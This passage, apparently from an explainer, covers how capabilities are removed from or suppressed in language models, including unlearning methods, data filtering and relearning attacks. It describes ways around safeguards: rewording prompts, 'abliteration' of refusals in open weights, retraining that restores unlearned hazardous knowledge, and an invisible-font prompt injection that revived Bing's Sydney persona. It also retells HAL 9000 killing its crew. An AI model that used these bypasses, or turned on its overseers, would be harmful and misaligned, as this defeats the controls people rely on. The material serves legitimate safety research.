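# Removing Capabilities, Memory and Communication from AI Models

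## What does it mean to strip down an AI model?

Stripping down an AI model means deliberately removing some of what it can do, remember or reach, and continuing to use what remains. Developers mostly consider this for safety. A model that writes good software can usually also find security flaws in other people's software, and a developer may want to release the programming skill without the ability to break into systems. Sometimes the motive is privacy or copyright, as when a person whose details ended up in the training data wants them removed.

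The best-known picture of stripping down an AI comes from fiction. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs the spacecraft Discovery One. HAL reports a fault in a communications unit, and Mission Control says the computer is wrong. The astronauts David Bowman and Frank Poole discuss disconnecting its higher brain functions in a pod where they think HAL cannot hear them, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole and the three crew members in hibernation, and locks Bowman out of the ship. Bowman gets back in and disconnects those functions "one by one", as Garfinkel put it in *Wired* in 1997, by pulling modules out of a rack. HAL's mind degrades with each module until it recites the date it went into operation and sings "Daisy Bell", while the ship keeps going. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same story, Bowman shuts down HAL's consciousness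 and leaves its autonomic functions intact.

The scene assumes that intelligence comes in separable layers, with reasoning and speech on top and routine control underneath, and that a technician can remove the top without disturbing the bottom. Whether the networks inside today's AI systems divide that neatly is an open empirical question. Clarke's 1982 sequel adds a detail that matters just as much for real models. HAL's creator restarts the computer, so whatever Bowman took away was evidently still there to put back.

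### The model and the system around it

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Written as a formula, the model is p(next token | text so far; θ), where θ stands for the weights, the trained numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A large model has billions of weights. Its knowledge of French, chess openings and the date of the Battle of Waterloo is all somewhere in θ, but the weights aren't sorted into labeled modules that would show a developer which ones matter for which of these.

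The weights start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model develops skills because they improve its predictions, without anyone teaching them one at a time. For example, a model that has picked up some Welsh grammar predicts Welsh text better than one that has not. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and is much shorter. The developer trains the same weights further, on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers, to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. The developer then normally freezes the weights, so ordinary conversations don't change them.

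A model appears to remember a conversation because the earlier text is still in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. The model uses all of this text to compute each new token, but it can't use text that someone has deleted or that no longer fits in the window.

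The product people use combines a model with ordinary software. The software may save notes to disk and feed them back to the model in the next session, which is one kind of memory, called persistent memory. It may also run tools for the model, such as a web search or a program that executes code, give the model access to a network, or pass messages between it and other AI agents. Each path by which information enters or leaves the system is called a channel. A developer can close any channel, or break one by accident, without changing the model's weights.

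Accidents of this sort can pass for damage to the model. In the spring of 2026 many users of Claude Code, the programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, decided that the model behind it had become stupider. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them trading benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed, with much speculation that Anthropic had deliberately "nerfed" the model to save money or computing power. The company denied that the changes had to do with computing constraints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three changes, all of them in the surrounding software:

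- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium.
- On March 26 it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had sat idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again at every later turn. The model carried on with less and less record of why it had done what it had done, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.
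- On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction to keep replies short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic had undone all three changes by April 20. Programmers who called the models directly, without Claude Code, had never had the problem. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check it by inspecting the weights, but at least one independent reader accepted it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in his weblog note *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models themselves "were not to blame".

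### Four operations

Suppose a developer has a model that translates Welsh into English and wants a version that does not. The developer could try four different approaches.

**Withholding** happens before the model exists. The developer filters Welsh text out of the training data and pre-trains a model on the rest, so that it isn't taught Welsh directly. The developer therefore has to decide what to withhold before training. If a Welsh-speaking model already exists, withholding Welsh means paying for a whole new training run.

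**Removal from the weights** starts with the finished model. The developer might train it to do worse on Welsh passages, while also training it on other text to preserve its other abilities. Or the developer might look for the parts of the network that matter most for Welsh and switch them off. This is called ablation, a term the AI pioneer Allen Newell borrowed from biology in the 1970s. When the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never learned the material, researchers call the process unlearning.

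**Suppression** keeps Welsh out of the model's output but leaves the ability in its weights. The developer can fine-tune the model to say that it does not handle Welsh, use the system prompt to tell it to say so, or run a filter that blocks any reply containing a translation.

**Disconnection** leaves the model unchanged but removes things around it, such as the online dictionary, the store of past translations, and the second agent that checked its drafts.

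A capability has been removed, rather than suppressed, only if the model no longer has it. Changing the model's weights doesn't guarantee this, because fine-tuning a model to refuse also changes its weights and can leave the ability intact.

Now give each of the four versions the same letter in Welsh and ask for a translation. If every operation has worked roughly as intended, one would expect something like this:

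| Operation | Reply to the letter | Welsh left in the weights | Quickest way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Guesses from names and loanwords | Stray scraps that got past the filter | Teaching it Welsh, by training or with a grammar and dictionary in the context window |
| Removal from the weights | Guesses or nonsense | Hard to tell: perhaps none, perhaps most of it | A little further training, if the removal was shallow |
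| Suppression | A refusal | All of it | Rewording the request, or taking off the filter |
| Disconnection | A decent translation with slips on rare words | All of it | Plugging the dictionary back in |

The withheld version and the version with Welsh removed may produce identical results on this one letter but still differ a lot internally. The withheld version was never trained on Welsh, so it has none to recover, while the other may have kept most of its Welsh in a form that no longer reaches the output. Deleting the Welsh texts took away knowledge of Welsh but did much less to the model's ability to work Welsh out using its general skill with languages, so a patient user who pastes in a good grammar book may still get a passable translation.

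The suppressed version refuses a direct request for a translation, but users can often get around the refusal. They might ask for an English summary of the letter instead, or claim to be a teacher marking homework. Such attempts to bring out the most a model can do are called elicitation, which includes giving the model tools and further training as well as using clever prompts.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

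A capability is a model's ability to perform a type of task, whether or not the model shows it. A disposition is what the model tends to do when it could act in several ways. The Welsh model with the refusals still has its old capability, but its disposition has changed.

HAL shows why it is useful to distinguish capabilities from dispositions, because nothing was wrong with its capabilities. It ran the ship, won at chess and read lips through a window. According to the novel, HAL's orders conflicted. Its basic job was to report information accurately and completely, but it was also told to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. HAL killed because of how it was disposed to respond to that conflict. Bowman was alone, short of time and unable to repair this disposition, so he removed HAL's capabilities.

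A developer worried about one of a model's skills can either train the model not to use it or make the model unable to. Training is easier and spares the model's other skills, but it leaves the unwanted skill in place for anyone who can undo the training. People who have a model's weights on their own computers routinely do this with a technique called "abliteration", from "ablation" and "obliteration". They find the internal activity associated with refusing and delete it, while keeping the rest of the model working. Making the model unable to use the skill is harder to do and harder to confirm, but if it works, nobody has to rely on the model's good behaviour.

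Residual competence is what a model can still do after losing a capability, memory or communication channel. It includes abilities the developer meant to keep, such as the Welsh model's French, and abilities that survive by accident, such as working through a Welsh letter with the help of a grammar book.

A relearning test gives the reduced model a little further training and checks whether the missing capability returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Suppose the reduced model needs *n* example sentences to reach a certain score in Welsh, and a comparable model that never saw Welsh needs *m*. If *n* is far below *m*, some of the Welsh was still in the weights. For the comparison to be reliable, the two models should differ only in their history with Welsh. The withheld version in the example would meet that condition, but developers rarely have such a model available.

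### "Lobotomised"

Outside the research literature, people use one word for all of this, and it owes much of its popularity to one week in 2023. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft previewed a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Users soon published conversations in which the chatbot, which often went by its internal code name Sydney, threatened people or declared its love to a *New York Times* columnist. Microsoft began restricting it on February 17, according to the South China Morning Post.

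Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice to testers, capped chat at 50 turns a day and 5 per session, where a turn is one question and one reply. The context had to be cleared at the end of each session. Microsoft said it set these limits because very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and added that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. The notice left out some other restrictions. Willison described aggressive filters that cut conversations off, and the chatbot began ending chats when someone asked about its feelings.

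Many early testers were furious. In *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI*, Tangermann quoted a Reddit user's remark that "of course MS lobotomized her" after the bad press. Gizmodo's *Mourn the Death of Sydney, Microsoft’s Lobotomized AI* used the word without quotation marks.

A lobotomy is an operation in which a surgeon permanently cuts connections in the brain's frontal lobes. The closest equivalent in an AI model would be ablation, and Microsoft announced nothing of that kind. The turn cap and the cleared context were disconnection, since they limited how much of a conversation could reach the model. The filters and refusals were suppression. A spokesperson said that the company had updated the service several times, so some retraining is possible, but what followed suggests that the model could still produce the Sydney persona. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing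 Bing Chat Back* reported that Microsoft had raised the cap to six turns per session within days, and the company later raised it to 30. Users with the right prompts could still bring the persona out. One used a web page that contained instructions to the chatbot in an invisible font colour.

The testers had lost something real all the same. One developer, whom Tangermann quoted, complained that the limits made it hard to work through complex coding problems, and five turns will do that to a long task however well the model programs. Meanwhile a fault that nobody wanted to keep was untouched. Asked by Tangermann whether the James Webb telescope took the first picture of an exoplanet, the restricted chatbot still said yes. (A telescope in Chile did, in 2004.)

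"Lobotomised" also suggests that the loss is permanent and inside the model. Someone who relies on the reduction for safety may then believe that a skill is gone when a reworded prompt would bring it back. Users who miss the old behaviour tend to blame the model when a setting is responsible, as many did with Claude Code in 2026. But they are sometimes right to suspect a deliberate cut. In June of that year, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had retreated from undisclosed limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

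## How is a capability taken out of a model that already has it?

The surest way to remove a capability is to retrain the model from scratch without the relevant material, but this is expensive, so developers look for shortcuts. Under the strict definition of unlearning, the measure of any shortcut is how closely its result matches the retrained model.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set the definition out in full. Call the whole training set D and the forget set F, where F is a part of D that somebody can list exactly. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, because training involves chance. The definition therefore compares the range of models that each procedure could produce:

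- Exact unlearning means that the models coming out of the unlearning procedure have the same probability distribution as models trained on D without F.
- Approximate unlearning means that the distance between the two distributions is no more than some tolerance τ.

Researchers can measure the distance on the weights or on the outputs. A popular choice comes from the mathematics of privacy. For every set S of possible models,

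Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are small, someone who examines the finished model can hardly tell which procedure produced it.

Yoon and colleagues argue that most of what language-model researchers call unlearning doesn't aim to match a model retrained without the unwanted data. Some methods lower the probability of chosen answers, while others scramble the model's internal activity on chosen inputs, overwrite one fact with another, train the model to reply that it doesn't know, or filter the output. None of these guarantees a match with a retrained model, and the benchmarks often don't check for one. TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, includes a retrained model for comparison, but several later papers used TOFU without it. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice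 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, only measures how many answers the model still gets right. A lower score isn't always better, because a retrained model would still guess and some of its guesses would be partly right, while a model that refuses everything scores zero.

Under the strict definition, unlearning can require making a model worse in ways that many developers won't like. Suppose a company trained its model on mathematical solutions that it took from a competitor's model without permission, and now has to remove them. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would be worse at it, so true unlearning must make the existing model worse too. A method that deliberately keeps the improvement may be very useful, but it isn't unlearning by this definition.

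A model retrained without one Welsh dictionary still knows Welsh, because it learned the language from thousands of other texts. Strict unlearning of the dictionary therefore doesn't remove that ability. This is fine for the dictionary's publisher, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to lose its Welsh.

For this reason, safety researchers mostly start from the skill rather than a list of documents. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines the forget set as a collection of examples of the unwanted skill, which need not come from the training data. Unlearning succeeds if the model stays bad at the skill even when someone tries hard to bring it out. The ideal is still a retrained model, which the paper calls an oracle. It is trained on the same data, minus everything directly related to the skill.

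### Pushing the answer's probability down

The simplest method runs training backwards. For a prompt x and an answer y, the ordinary training loss is

L = −log p(y | x; θ),

which is small when the model gives the answer a high probability. Training moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L, the gradient, records how the loss responds to each weight. Gradient ascent flips the sign for the forget set, θ ← θ + η∇L, so each step makes the unwanted answer less likely.

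In gradient ascent, the loss has no upper limit. It is 0.7 when the answer has a probability of one half, 4.6 at one in a hundred and 13.8 at one in a million, so training can always raise it further. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for a token is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. In ordinary training this slope approaches 0 as p approaches 1, but in gradient ascent p approaches 0, so the slope is close to its maximum size when the model has already stopped giving the answer. Training therefore keeps damaging whatever helped to produce the answer, including the grammar and common words that all text depends on. Researchers call this catastrophic collapse.

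An obvious fix is to train on retained material at the same time, as gradient difference (GradDiff) does by minimising −L_forget + L_retain. This slows the damage, but the first term still has no lower bound, and both terms update many of the same weights.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offered a replacement for the loss itself. In preference training, a developer shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the bad answer of each pair. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Then

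L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As r falls towards 0 the loss falls towards 0 and can go no lower. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making the process more stable.

The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. By the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was, the factor has dropped to about 0.02 with β = 1, but only to about 0.77 with β = 0.1. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β goes to 0.

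NPO is gentler, but it may remove very little of a capability when side effects are tightly limited. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and stopped once the model's predictions on ordinary text had changed slightly. With five worked examples in the prompt, the treated model scored 0.511 on WMDP biology questions, compared with 0.517 for the original.

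Entropy maximisation (MaxEnt) trains the model towards a fixed target, which is to give every possible next token the same probability on forget text. If the vocabulary has V tokens, that probability is 1/V. The method minimises L_uniform + L_retain, where the first term measures how far the model's predictions on forget text are from uniform. Once the model reaches the target, the first term is zero and stops changing the model. MaxEnt can work well for spoiling answers, but it doesn't make the model behave like one that had never seen the material. Even the Welsh translator trained without Welsh would predict a full stop at the end of a sentence and recognise an English surname.

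### Sending the activations somewhere else

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with WMDP, works inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces an activation for each token, a list of often thousands of numbers that later layers use as input. RMU picks a random direction u and trains chosen layers with the loss

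L = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖².

Here h is the current activation and h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The constant c sets the random target's distance from the origin, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes activations on forget text towards this meaningless target, which leaves later layers with little usable information. The second term keeps activations on retain text near their original values.

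A toy layer with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to work through an update by hand. Suppose the first input is 1 for any text about biology, and the second is 1 only for text about a dangerous pathogen. Harmless biology text then gives the input (1, 0), and forget text gives (1, 1). The layer multiplies each input by a column of weights and adds the results. The columns start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each activation equals its input. Let the random target c·u be (−3, 4).

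1. The activation on forget text, (1, 1), misses the target by (4, −3), a distance of 5. The activation on harmless text hasn't moved, so the second term is zero.
2. The gradient for each column is twice the miss times that column's input. Both inputs are 1 for forget text, so both columns get (8, −6).
3. With a step size of 0.1, subtract (0.8, −0.6) from each column. The columns become (0.2, 0.6) and (−0.8, 1.6).
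4. The activation on forget text is now the sum of the columns, (−0.6, 2.2), which is only 3 away from the target. But harmless text also uses the first column, and its activation has slid from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.6), a distance of 1.
5. At the next update the second term pulls back. With α = 5, the error on harmless text shrinks from 1 to 0.6, while the forget activation creeps from 3 to 2.8 away from its target.

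If this went on long enough, the columns would settle at (1, 0) and (−4, 4). Harmless text would produce its original activation again, and the whole change would be in the column that only the pathogen text uses. Real networks, however, have no input reserved for one pathogen, and the two sets of text share far more than a single number.

RMU can also damage wanted capabilities without fully removing the unwanted ones. Lee and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After RMU, the model still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. After MaxEnt, the figures were 1.3% and 80%.

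### Cutting more precisely

In the toy example, someone could undo half of the first update by training the model further on harmless biology, without mentioning the pathogen. This would restore the first column to (1, 0) and move the activation on forget text from (−0.6, 2.2) to (0.2, 1.6), halfway back to where it started.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that real unlearning fails for much the same reason. They calculated the weight update that would make a small Llama model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". By their measure of overlap, this update would disrupt the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as it disrupts the Paris fact. It would affect the Russian version of the Paris sentence only 16% as strongly, and the Portuguese version 4%.

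They also did 50 unlearning runs and attacked each resulting model with the same further training. The attack could usually reverse the unlearning that happened after loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%, but not the unlearning before that point. They observed this in their own set-up and found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error. The result fits the explanation, since an attacker's text on related subjects would repair damage to shared knowledge.

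An earlier method took a simpler approach to the same problem. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, calculate two gradients for each weight, g_u for the unlearning loss and g_r for the retain loss, and apply the rule

g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and g = 0 otherwise.

The rule updates a weight whose gradients are 0.3 and 0.1, but not one whose gradients are −0.2 and 0.1. For a small step η, the retain loss changes by about −η times the sum of g_r · g over all the weights. The rule keeps only terms that are positive or zero, so the retain loss should fall slightly or stay the same. A single batch of text gives a noisy g_r, so MUDMAN uses the sign of a running average over many batches.

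The full method, MUDMAN, has two more parts. First, it trains a copy of the model to be good at the forget material, calculates the unlearning gradient on that copy and applies it to the original. The team hypothesizes that ordinary unlearning soon makes the harmful parts of the network inactive, so gradients can't reach them, and that training the copy reactivates them. Second, MUDMAN rescales the gradient to a constant size, because unlearning slows down as gradients shrink.

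Tests covered Python programming and hazardous biology, on three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters (weights), all small by present standards. After relearning, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method for making models resistant to tampering, and the sign rule accounted for most of the gain. But this was a reduced version of TAR, because the team had removed its first stage to make the comparison cleaner.

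Filtering weight by weight missed much of the disruption. In the later Paris experiment, masking single weights left disruption to another fact at 33% of the useful effect, while masking whole rows and columns reduced it to 5%. This is because a layer's update is the product of the activations coming into the layer and the gradients coming back from its output, just as each toy column's update was the input times the miss. If part of the incoming activation is common to all biology, the harm it causes spreads across a whole column of weights.

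CIR therefore cleans the two ingredients before multiplying them. It works on the network's MLP modules, the parts of each layer that hold much of a model's factual knowledge. For each one it takes these steps:

1. Collect the activations and output gradients over the forget texts.
2. Find the average activation and the 24 directions in which activations vary most, known as principal components. Do the same for the gradients, with 36 directions.
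3. Subtract from each activation the part that lies along the average and along each of the 24 directions, and do likewise for the gradients. Directions that turn up in text after text are unlikely to be specific to one hazardous fact.
4. Multiply what remains to get the weight update, and recompute the directions after each pass through the data.

CIR's loss is roughly the dot product of a module's current and original outputs, and it stops falling at zero, when the two are at right angles.

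Applied to the toy layer, this cleaning removes the shared first input, so the forget text's (1, 1) becomes (0, 1) and only the second column changes:

| After one update | Ordinary step | Shared part removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on forget text has moved by | 2 | 1 |
| Activation on harmless text has moved by | 1 | 0 |
| Movement on forget text left after retraining on harmless text | 1 | 1 |

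The cleaned step looks weaker at first. It keeps everything it achieves, though, and does no damage on the way.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and Yang removed facts drawn from 144 biology and 203 cyber questions in WMDP, then retrained the model for 100 passes on other facts from the same subjects. They report that, measured after this attack, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best rival method on biology and 30 times as much on cyber, and that it took under 3 seconds of processor time per fact. The paper's abstract instead gives "over 30×", and the NeurIPS abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* gives 30 times for biology and 6 for cyber.

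These multiples need careful reading because the rivals achieved so little. If the best of them lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, a drop of 40 points counts as 80 times better. The paper's other headline figure, 30 times less disruption, is the ratio of two limits that the researchers chose. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the rivals a 3% rise because at 0.1% none of them had cut accuracy by more than one point. The looser limit gave the rivals a generous advantage, which counts in CIR's favour. Without any training on retain text, CIR still left accuracy after the attack at 51% on biology and 41% on cyber.

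RepSelect, the 2026 follow-up, tests the idea much more widely, on three model families and five datasets. Two of the datasets cover tendencies (flattering users and giving abusive answers about animals) instead of facts. RepSelect weakens the common directions in proportion to their strength, whereas CIR deletes them. It first trains a small add-on that brings out the unwanted behaviour, because the method can't target a tendency that the model isn't showing.

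To find out why older methods fail, Sondej and colleagues compared where different kinds of training change the network. About a third of the measured change from an attacker's retraining (34%) was in the 50 strongest directions of the forget text's activations. The share for older unlearning methods was 33% to 41%, so the attack changed the same parts of the network as the defence. For RepSelect, the share was about 6%. After an attack, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best competing method, with a median of 10.

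The absolute results vary a lot. On hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B, the average per-token probability of the right answer was 0.017 after unlearning and still only 0.033 after the attack. On the animal-abuse set, only a 13% reduction in per-token probability survived the attack. The team points out that this reduction compounds, so a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87^50). But that figure applies to one exact wording, and an abusive answer can be worded in many ways.

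### Rebuilding the model from its outputs

All these methods edit the original weights and leave most of what was there in place. An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that this is a large part of the problem. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs matched almost perfectly.

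Judging by its outputs, the bilingual copy had lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained it on Korean text again, it picked up the language much faster than the oracle did. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. This is also a problem for the approximate definition of unlearning. If researchers measure distance on outputs alone, the bilingual copy meets the definition even though it evidently retains much of its Korean.

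Training one model (the student) to copy another's outputs (the teacher's) is known as distillation, and developers already do it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues found that distilling an unlearned model into a student with random weights passed on the wanted skills and left most of the unwanted ones behind. But it meant training a whole new model. Their cheaper version, called UNDO (for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), keeps part of the old one:

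1. Suppress the skill with an ordinary method such as MaxEnt. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy by setting its weights to (1 − α)θ + αβN, where θ stands for the teacher's weights and N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which the team used in its main comparisons, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and picks up a little noise.
3. Train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained skills, or has been through the pre-training data once.

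The third step can use unsorted text, including Korean, because the student learns from the teacher's predictions, not the text itself. The teacher's predictions on Korean are nearly useless, so the student learns almost no Korean from them. The damage in step two has already disrupted much of the Korean ability still hidden in the copied weights, and step three does not restore it. A larger α disrupts more of this ability but makes the repair take longer.

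At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the process used 60–80% of the compute that retraining did. Only 0.01% of the pre-training data had to be labeled, enough to identify what the first step should suppress, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. The saving in labels probably matters more to a large developer, because 60–80% of the compute for a pre-training run is still very expensive. A company that was going to distill its model anyway can get this resistance to relearning at little extra cost.

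Those figures come from small models that the researchers built to test removing Korean or arithmetic. With Google's Gemma-2-2B, UNDO still slowed relearning on WMDP, but it lowered performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88%, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, on text amounting to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, but this explanation, though plausible, is so far unconfirmed.

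The RepSelect paper disputes that durable removal requires rebuilding the model, and offers its results as evidence that a well-targeted edit can be enough. It left full distillation out of its comparison because of the cost. The attack on RepSelect made ten training passes over a few hundred examples similar to the forget set, while the attack on UNDO's small models trained for up to 500 steps on the forget set itself. Only Lee and colleagues had a model that never learned the subject to compare with, in the Korean and arithmetic experiments.

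## Can a model be trained so that a capability is absent or detachable?

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the unwanted skill. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can instead use data filtering, which removes the relevant material from the training data. But the developer has to find that material first, and the finished model lacks the skill even for users with good reasons to want it. A newer approach, gradient routing, leaves the material in but steers most of what the model learns from it into a reserved set of weights, which the developer can later delete or switch off.

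### Filtering documents

A large training set has hundreds of millions of documents, so a program has to decide which ones to drop. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, trying to leave out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge they used the biology part of WMDP. Their full filter has two stages:

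1. **A blocklist.** The team had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the hazardous topics. A document with two or more of these terms goes on to the next stage. About 92% of documents have fewer and pass straight into the training set.
2. **A classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled examples, scores each remaining document for how likely it is to be hazardous. The filter drops documents that score above a threshold.

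The blocklist only matches strings of letters, which takes very little compute. Even with the classifier, the whole process added less than 1% to the training compute.

The team also tried a "strong" filter that used the blocklist alone. It dropped 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pre-training and 9.36% in the annealing phase, a shorter final stretch on higher-quality text. The "weak" filter also used the blocklist alone in the main phase, but it used both stages in the annealing phase, where it dropped 4.96% of documents. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on a little of their remaining text twice.

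A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest answer. To measure the effect more carefully, O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. One has the 868 multiple-choice questions left after removing those that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. The other is a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the testers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either.

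| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze test but roughly ten points better than guessing on multiple choice, so either some hazardous biology got past the filter or the models were still getting hints from the answer options. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading comprehension test, which a biology filter has no obvious reason to improve, so the difference may well be noise.

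Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did a similar experiment at Anthropic. They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and again trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% "relative compared to random baseline performance", and the models kept their useful abilities. According to a third-party summary with the same title, the score fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. If guessing scores 25%, the margin over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

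### Why ignorance lasts longer than unlearning

Filtering requires a new training run, which would hardly be worth the cost if all filtering did was match unlearning on ordinary tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, the two scored about the same at first. The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which, much like RMU, retrains a finished model to change the direction of its activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking scored slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse on the cloze test.

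The difference showed up when the team attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on the hazardous papers themselves. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (two passes through the collection) and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filtered models withstood over ten times as much of it as models with the best post-training defences. Filtering was the better defence against every kind of tampering but one, an attack that alters the model's internal activations directly. That attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test, and the team suspects that it taught the model general tricks for multiple choice.

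In a milder attack, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no hazardous biology in it. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia text couldn't have taught the circuit-broken models the hazardous biology, so that knowledge must have been in their weights all along. Circuit breaking had changed how the models handled hazardous text, and almost any further training could disrupt that change. A filtered model has no such change to disrupt, so an attacker has to teach it the biology, using the kind of text that the developer left out.

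This matters most when a developer publishes the weights. EleutherAI led the research, and its shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, points out that suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only if users have to go through an interface that the developer monitors.

O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand, so needing 10,000 steps isn't a high barrier. They think the shortage of good training text may be a bigger barrier, noting that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But the papers in the hazardous collection came from PubMed, a public database. An attacker would have to pay someone who knows which papers to choose, but that could cost much less than writing a benchmark. A filtered model can also use a missing fact if someone puts it in the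 prompt.

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered training data for unsafe content in general, because unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several of the resulting models and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They guess that a filter can find most of the documents containing a fact about a virus because there are relatively few of them, whereas a model can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without having learned any particular fact.

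Replacing missing facts with wrong ones didn't help either. *Deep Ignorance* used Claude to rewrite the hazardous papers with errors in them and added the results to the annealing data. This was no better than filtering alone, and often raised the scores on the hazardous questions. The paper suggests that even inaccurate text about biology may have helped the model exploit patterns in the test.

### Filtering single tokens

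Dropping whole documents is crude. If a history of a hospital contains one paragraph of medicine, a developer who wants a model without medical knowledge has to drop the whole history or leave that paragraph in. Even small fragments can matter, as when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages in 2019 and the model learned some basic French from a few pages that quoted a phrase or two of it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried filtering training data one token at a time. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they aimed to remove medical knowledge and keep knowledge of biology. A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document, and the developer can then handle them in one of two ways. For example, a document might contain the sentence "The board met on Tuesday to hear whether metformin lowers blood sugar".

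- With loss masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but training skips the part of the loss that comes from predicting "metformin lowers blood sugar".
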